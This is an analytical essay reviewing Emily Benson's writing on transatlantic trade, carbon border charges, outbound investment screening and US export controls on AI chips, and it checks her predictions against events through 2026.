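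By December 2023, Benson was arguing in *Transatlantic Trade and Climate* that the United States should work with the scheme, acknowledge its usefulness and adopt the EU's methods of carbon accounting. The EU had been collecting emissions data since 2005, while the American government was still asking its trade commission to find out how much carbon the country's steel and aluminium industries emitted. She thought the two sides could finish a proposed metals deal sooner if they recognised each other's methods. The deal would replace American steel and aluminium tariffs with terms that favoured cleaner metal. In return, she argued, Europeans should accept that the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, could not have passed without its protectionist parts.

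Adopting the accounting system behind Europe's carbon price was a sensible way to save time, but Benson did not dwell on the political drawbacks. Congress had repeatedly declined to set a carbon price. The Institute for China-America Studies in Washington also warned that aligning with the EU scheme reduces trade friction but can leave other countries following rules they did not write. The US and the EU never concluded the metals deal, whose troubled history Unger and Quitzow examine in *Between hope and failure*.

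Other critics doubted the scheme itself. Erixon argued in *Europe's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* that shifts in trade and retaliation could undo some of its climate benefit. Benson and her co-authors had also seen that exporters might send their clean goods to Europe and sell the dirty ones elsewhere. They thought the EU could defend the scheme at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but would have a better case if it spent the revenue on climate policy instead of adding it to the general budget. Dow, an American chemicals company, paid for their brief and had a clear interest in the subject, because the EU was then considering extending the charge to organic chemicals and polymers.

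Bertelsen (2026) noted in *The EU CBAM's Rocky Debut* that in January 2026 the EU became the first place to charge for the carbon emitted in making imports. The revenue is still contentious. In June 2026 MIT CEEPR (2026), an energy policy centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ways for exporting countries to keep the money by raising what their own producers pay for carbon.

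Benson wrote in 2023 that the EU was very unlikely to amend its carbon border law to suit American negotiators. The EU amended the law in 2025, mainly to exempt most importers bringing in less than 50 tonnes a year, but did not give American producers a general exemption. In that year's trade framework with the US, however, it promised to "work to provide additional flexibilities", according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *US-EU Trade Agreement*. European officials had previously resisted discussing the charge in trade talks.

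Britain plans to start its own carbon border charge in 2027, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026). Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in late 2025 that would combine a domestic carbon fee with carbon tariffs, as described in CSIS's *Can the 2025 Clean Competition Act Cut Global Emissions*. Under such a law, American exporters could deduct their domestic carbon payments from Europe's charge.

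### Screening investment in China

Outbound investment screening is meant to catch deals that export controls miss, such as an American venture capital fund buying a stake in a Chinese start-up that designs AI chips. The fund needs no export licence because no controlled goods or software leave the United States, but the start-up gets money and may also get contacts and advice.

In *Trade and Investment Controls*, from the summer of 2022, Benson described an attempt by Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn to create such a system. Business groups thought their bill too broad, and Senator Pat Toomey argued that existing export controls were enough. Congress left the proposal out of the CHIPS and Science Act.

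Benson took seriously the objection that screening outbound investment would duplicate existing controls. Early in 2023 she, Francesca Ghiretti and Daniel Elizalde wrote in *Transatlantic Approaches to Outbound Investment Screening* that "transferring money is not transferring technology", and that a deal requiring the transfer of controlled technology would already need a licence. But they recognised that investment could help a Chinese company develop its own technology. They left open whether this gap justified a new system, and advised the EU to collect data before deciding.

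They expected American and European rules to differ in three ways:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The federal government | Mostly member states, which control national security policy |
| What it covers | A broad range of capital and other transfers | Probably only direct investment |
| Which countries | Named countries, above all China | No country singled out |

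The difference over China was the hardest to resolve. Steinberg and Benson noted in *Evaluating Europe's Economic Security Strategy* (2023) that Brussels did not officially regard China as a security threat and that many member states feared retaliation.

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023) describes the order. The order was much narrower than the Casey–Cornyn bill, which also covered biotechnology and critical minerals. The Treasury's rule, which took effect in January 2025, bans some deals and requires investors to report others. Congress put the system into law in December 2025 and added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing.

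The EU moved more slowly. When the European Commission published a white paper on the subject in January 2024, Benson, Steinberg and Pau Alvarez-Aragones pointed out in *The European Union's Economic Security Strategy Update* that neither side had enough information about these investments. They now thought a screening system would be useful even before governments decided what to ban, because it could show where the money was going. A year later the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments in chips, AI and quantum technology.

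Benson and her co-authors estimated in early 2023 that if the European Commission proposed a regulation on outbound investment screening that year, it could be in force by 2026. The Commission did not propose one that year, and as of late 2026 the EU is not known to have a binding law on such screening.

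## What has she argued since leaving government?

Benson has published little under her own name since she left the Commerce Department in February 2025. The fullest account of her views is *Memory Serves*, an article on South Korea that the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) published on 23 September 2025. A month later, the French think tank Institut Montaigne interviewed her about chip controls in *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025). She had mostly recommended policies at CSIS, but in these two pieces she mostly explained what the Trump administration was doing and predicted what it would do next. Readers can therefore check her judgement against later events.

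### Tariffs and the cost of new factories

The administration argued that offshoring had hollowed out American manufacturing and weakened the industries that supply the military, and it used tariffs to push companies to build in the United States. Benson reported that tariff revenue had grown from $78 billion to $152 billion "this year", but did not say which months she was comparing. She thought the revenue made tariffs a "sticky policy tool", presumably because governments seldom give up money they have started to spend.

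The two aims conflict in the long run. If a Korean company moves a production line to Texas, it stops paying the tariff on what it makes there. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, a discussion of chip tariffs, makes the related point that the revenue disappears if the president bargains the tariffs away.

Benson's more original point was that tariffs change who pays for reshoring. Under President Biden, taxpayers covered part of the cost of a new chip factory through subsidies. Under tariffs, a company either builds in the United States at its own expense or pays the duty, and passes some of the cost to its customers. The January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan followed this pattern. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American manufacturing in return for lower chip tariffs, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for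 Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent if too little of Taiwan's chip production moved. The government still pays part of the cost through a tax credit for new chip factories, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in July 2025.

Benson also urged her readers to recognise "the cohesiveness of the U.S. agenda" on trade and technology. This is harder to accept because Rhodium Group's *Trump Has a Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* describes a significant tension between the two. Broad tariffs on chips, and on products containing them, would make American data centres more expensive to build. The administration seems to have recognised the problem. Its January 2026 tariff of 25 percent on certain advanced chips exempted some uses, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Responds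 to U.S. Tariffs on Advanced Semiconductors and Critical Minerals*.

### Selling American AI as a package

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. Benson thought the most important part for other countries was the proposal to bundle American AI products into a single package for foreign customers.

A government that wants to set up a national AI service could buy processors from Nvidia, rent cloud capacity from Microsoft and license a model from OpenAI, negotiating each contract separately. Or it could go to Huawei, which combines hardware and software in one package and, Benson wrote, charges much less. Under the American plan, a consortium of companies would make a joint offer covering the "full stack", from chips to cloud services. The administration hoped this would protect the companies' market share and give the United States more influence over countries that came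 to depend on its technology.

The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy, partly to stop the chips from reaching China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and then approved large chip sales to the Middle East. Benson called this a fundamental shift in American thinking, but warned that it did not mean "unfettered exports". Washington would still want to decide who got the technology and on what terms.

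She had three doubts about whether the plan would work. First, she doubted that allies would adopt matching export controls unless Washington declassified or shared its reasons for them. A Dutch or Korean minister who has to tell a company to give up sales needs to be able to show the company why. Benson and Mouradian had made much the same complaint in 2023.

Better evidence would help persuade allies, but it would not address their resentment. In a podcast description, Lawfare asked whether allies would join American controls after being hit with tariffs, an obstacle that Benson's article leaves out. The January 2026 decision to let China buy better chips made persuading them even harder. Whatever the classified evidence contains, an ally can reasonably ask why its own companies should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia gains them.

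Her second doubt was about reliability. Officials and companies had shown interest in geofencing, which means designing a product to work only in approved places, and Benson thought foreign buyers would need reassurance that American technology would remain available to them. Congress has since taken up the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, as Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains. A cautious buyer may worry that verifying a chip's location will lead to switching it off, though the two are different.

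The clearest support for this doubt came in June 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both (Masnick, 2026, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*). Access returned on 1 July, but any foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 learned from the short interruption that Washington could take the model away without notice.

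Her third doubt was about the role of foreign companies in the consortium, which nobody had defined. This matters a great deal to South Korea, because an "American" AI system usually contains Korean memory. Samsung might be a full partner with a share in the contracts, or only a supplier of parts.

### South Korea's memory chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed close to an AI processor. The processor can calculate only as fast as data arrives, so a shortage of HBM limits how many AI systems anyone can build. Benson put SK Hynix's share of the world market at about 55 percent and Samsung's at 40 percent, leaving about 5 percent for everyone else, chiefly the American company Micron.

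She concluded that Korean companies had "outsized influence" over AI hardware and could use it to win a place in the American export plan, partly by investing more in the United States. Their influence is hard to dispute, because Washington needs SK Hynix and Samsung to supply the memory if it wants to export AI systems in large numbers.

South Korea has less influence when the subject is China. In December 2024, while Benson was at the Commerce Department, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under the foreign direct product rule, these controls can cover memory made in South Korea because Korean factories use American tools. The United States could therefore already legally block many of the sales it worried about without Seoul's agreement. Benson treated the new controls as a reason for the two governments to coordinate more closely,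 but did not discuss how far they reduced South Korea's bargaining power.

The publisher also has an interest in this argument. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people and organisations to disclose that they work for foreign principals, and KEI is registered under it as an agent of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a South Korean public corporation. The article carries a notice saying so, and KEI filed a copy with the US Justice Department the day after publication. An institute with this backing has an obvious reason to publish an article calling South Korea "an indispensable partner", so the passages on Korean leverage call for more caution than the rest. None of this shows that anyone told Benson what to write, and her doubts about American policy are sensible whoever published them.

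Benson's employer, Minerva, also has an interest in export rules. It sells advice on political risk, so it benefits when companies regard the rules as important and hard to predict. Its unnamed clients may also gain or lose from particular rules. *Who controls AI?* (Terzer, 2026) introduces a podcast episode in which Minerva's president, Kevin Allison, discussed the same rules for a business audience.

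### Why Washington reopened chip sales to China

By October 2025 the administration had lifted a ban on selling some Nvidia AI chips to China. Benson told Institut Montaigne that the decision resembled the thinking of the years after the Cold War, when American officials often saw exports as good business, especially if foreign customers came to depend on them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the dispute over this idea. Supporters expect sales to keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers. Opponents reply that the sales fill gaps in China's production while its government continues to pursue self-reliance.

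She gave several reasons for the change. American voters were paying less attention to China than they had after the 2023 spy balloon incident. Presidents Trump and Xi both wanted calm before a summit. BIS had lost staff, and its remaining 218 people were handling about 30,000 licence applications, or nearly 140 each. Political appointees were making decisions that technical staff used to make.

Joris Teer, an analyst at the European Union's security research institute, put more weight on Chinese pressure. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) described how Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals that industries around the world need. Soon afterwards, Trump lowered tariffs and allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, and later the more powerful H200.

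Benson listed tighter Chinese export restrictions among the events that could push Washington back to a tougher policy, but according to Teer, such restrictions had already led Washington to soften its policy. The sequence of events in 2025 supports Teer's account, although it does not prove what motivated the president. Benson was right about the short-term direction. She expected a period of economic calm between the two countries, and about two weeks after the interview BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

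In January 2026 the bureau went further. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips bound for China, and promised to consider each application on its merits. A chip qualifies if it falls below two limits:

- **Computing power:** its total processing performance must be under 21,000. This score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.
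- **Memory speed:** its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. For chips of this kind, that is in effect a limit on their HBM.

The exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. It can ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where the new 25 percent tariff can apply. This arrangement combines tariffs with export controls, which supports Benson's decision to analyse them together.

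### Concessions from allies, or rules without them

Benson's main prediction in the Korea article was that the administration would "likely seek additional export control concessions from allies" even as it relaxed some of its own rules. But she expected that Washington probably would not ask for major concessions until it had concluded "a broader trade and investment deal", apparently with China.

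The public record only partly supports this prediction. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that included commitments to cooperate with American export controls. But Taiwan's main concession in January 2026 was investment. The United States made that year's largest changes to the rules on AI chips under its own law, so it didn't need any ally's consent. Private requests to allies may never become public, so the prediction could have been more accurate than it looks.

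A month later she made a better prediction, telling Institut Montaigne that she expected "more extraterritorial rule-making by Washington", often taking effect at once and with little regard for whether foreign partners were ready. She also thought the administration preferred bargaining with one country at a time to long multilateral negotiations.

Two measures in 2026 fit that description. In May, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained. The January rule had kept the presumption of refusal for these subsidiaries. A Chinese company could therefore apply to import H200s into Shanghai with some hope of success, while its Singapore subsidiary could expect a refusal.

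The second measure closed a much larger gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. So a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally use thousands of them over the internet, for instance in a Malaysian data centre.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released the text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, a small number for a large AI data centre.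 Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public has 60 days to comment on the rule.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but brought back some of its cautious approach. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that companies there will pass them on to China. Malaysia is covered even though it promised to cooperate. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt, subject to reporting, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This partly answers Benson's question about the role of foreign firms, though not in a way that should encourage them.

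South Korea is not among the five countries, and the remote access control does not cover HBM sold separately. The rule therefore did not present South Korea with the awkward choice between the United States and China that Benson had feared.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed work on the rule and that it was "written by" them. This also supports her remark about political control, but it weakens her suggestion that a staff shortage at BIS left little room for major changes, since other parts of the government could do the drafting. Her prediction about sudden rules that apply abroad was fairly safe, because BIS had used such rules since well before 2025 and the 2018 export control statute lets it skip advance notice and public comment.

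If Washington is going to act this way, allies need a different strategy from the one Benson discussed in 2023, when she focused mainly on how the United States could win their support. In the interview she advised Europe to make more use of its leverage, because neither the United States nor China could produce advanced technology without certain European companies. She wanted the EU to prepare for Chinese retaliation and to reconsider whether its export controls should avoid naming countries. Since three American companies dominate Europe's cloud market, she also suggested formal agreements with American firms, with defined retaliatory measures if the firms broke them.
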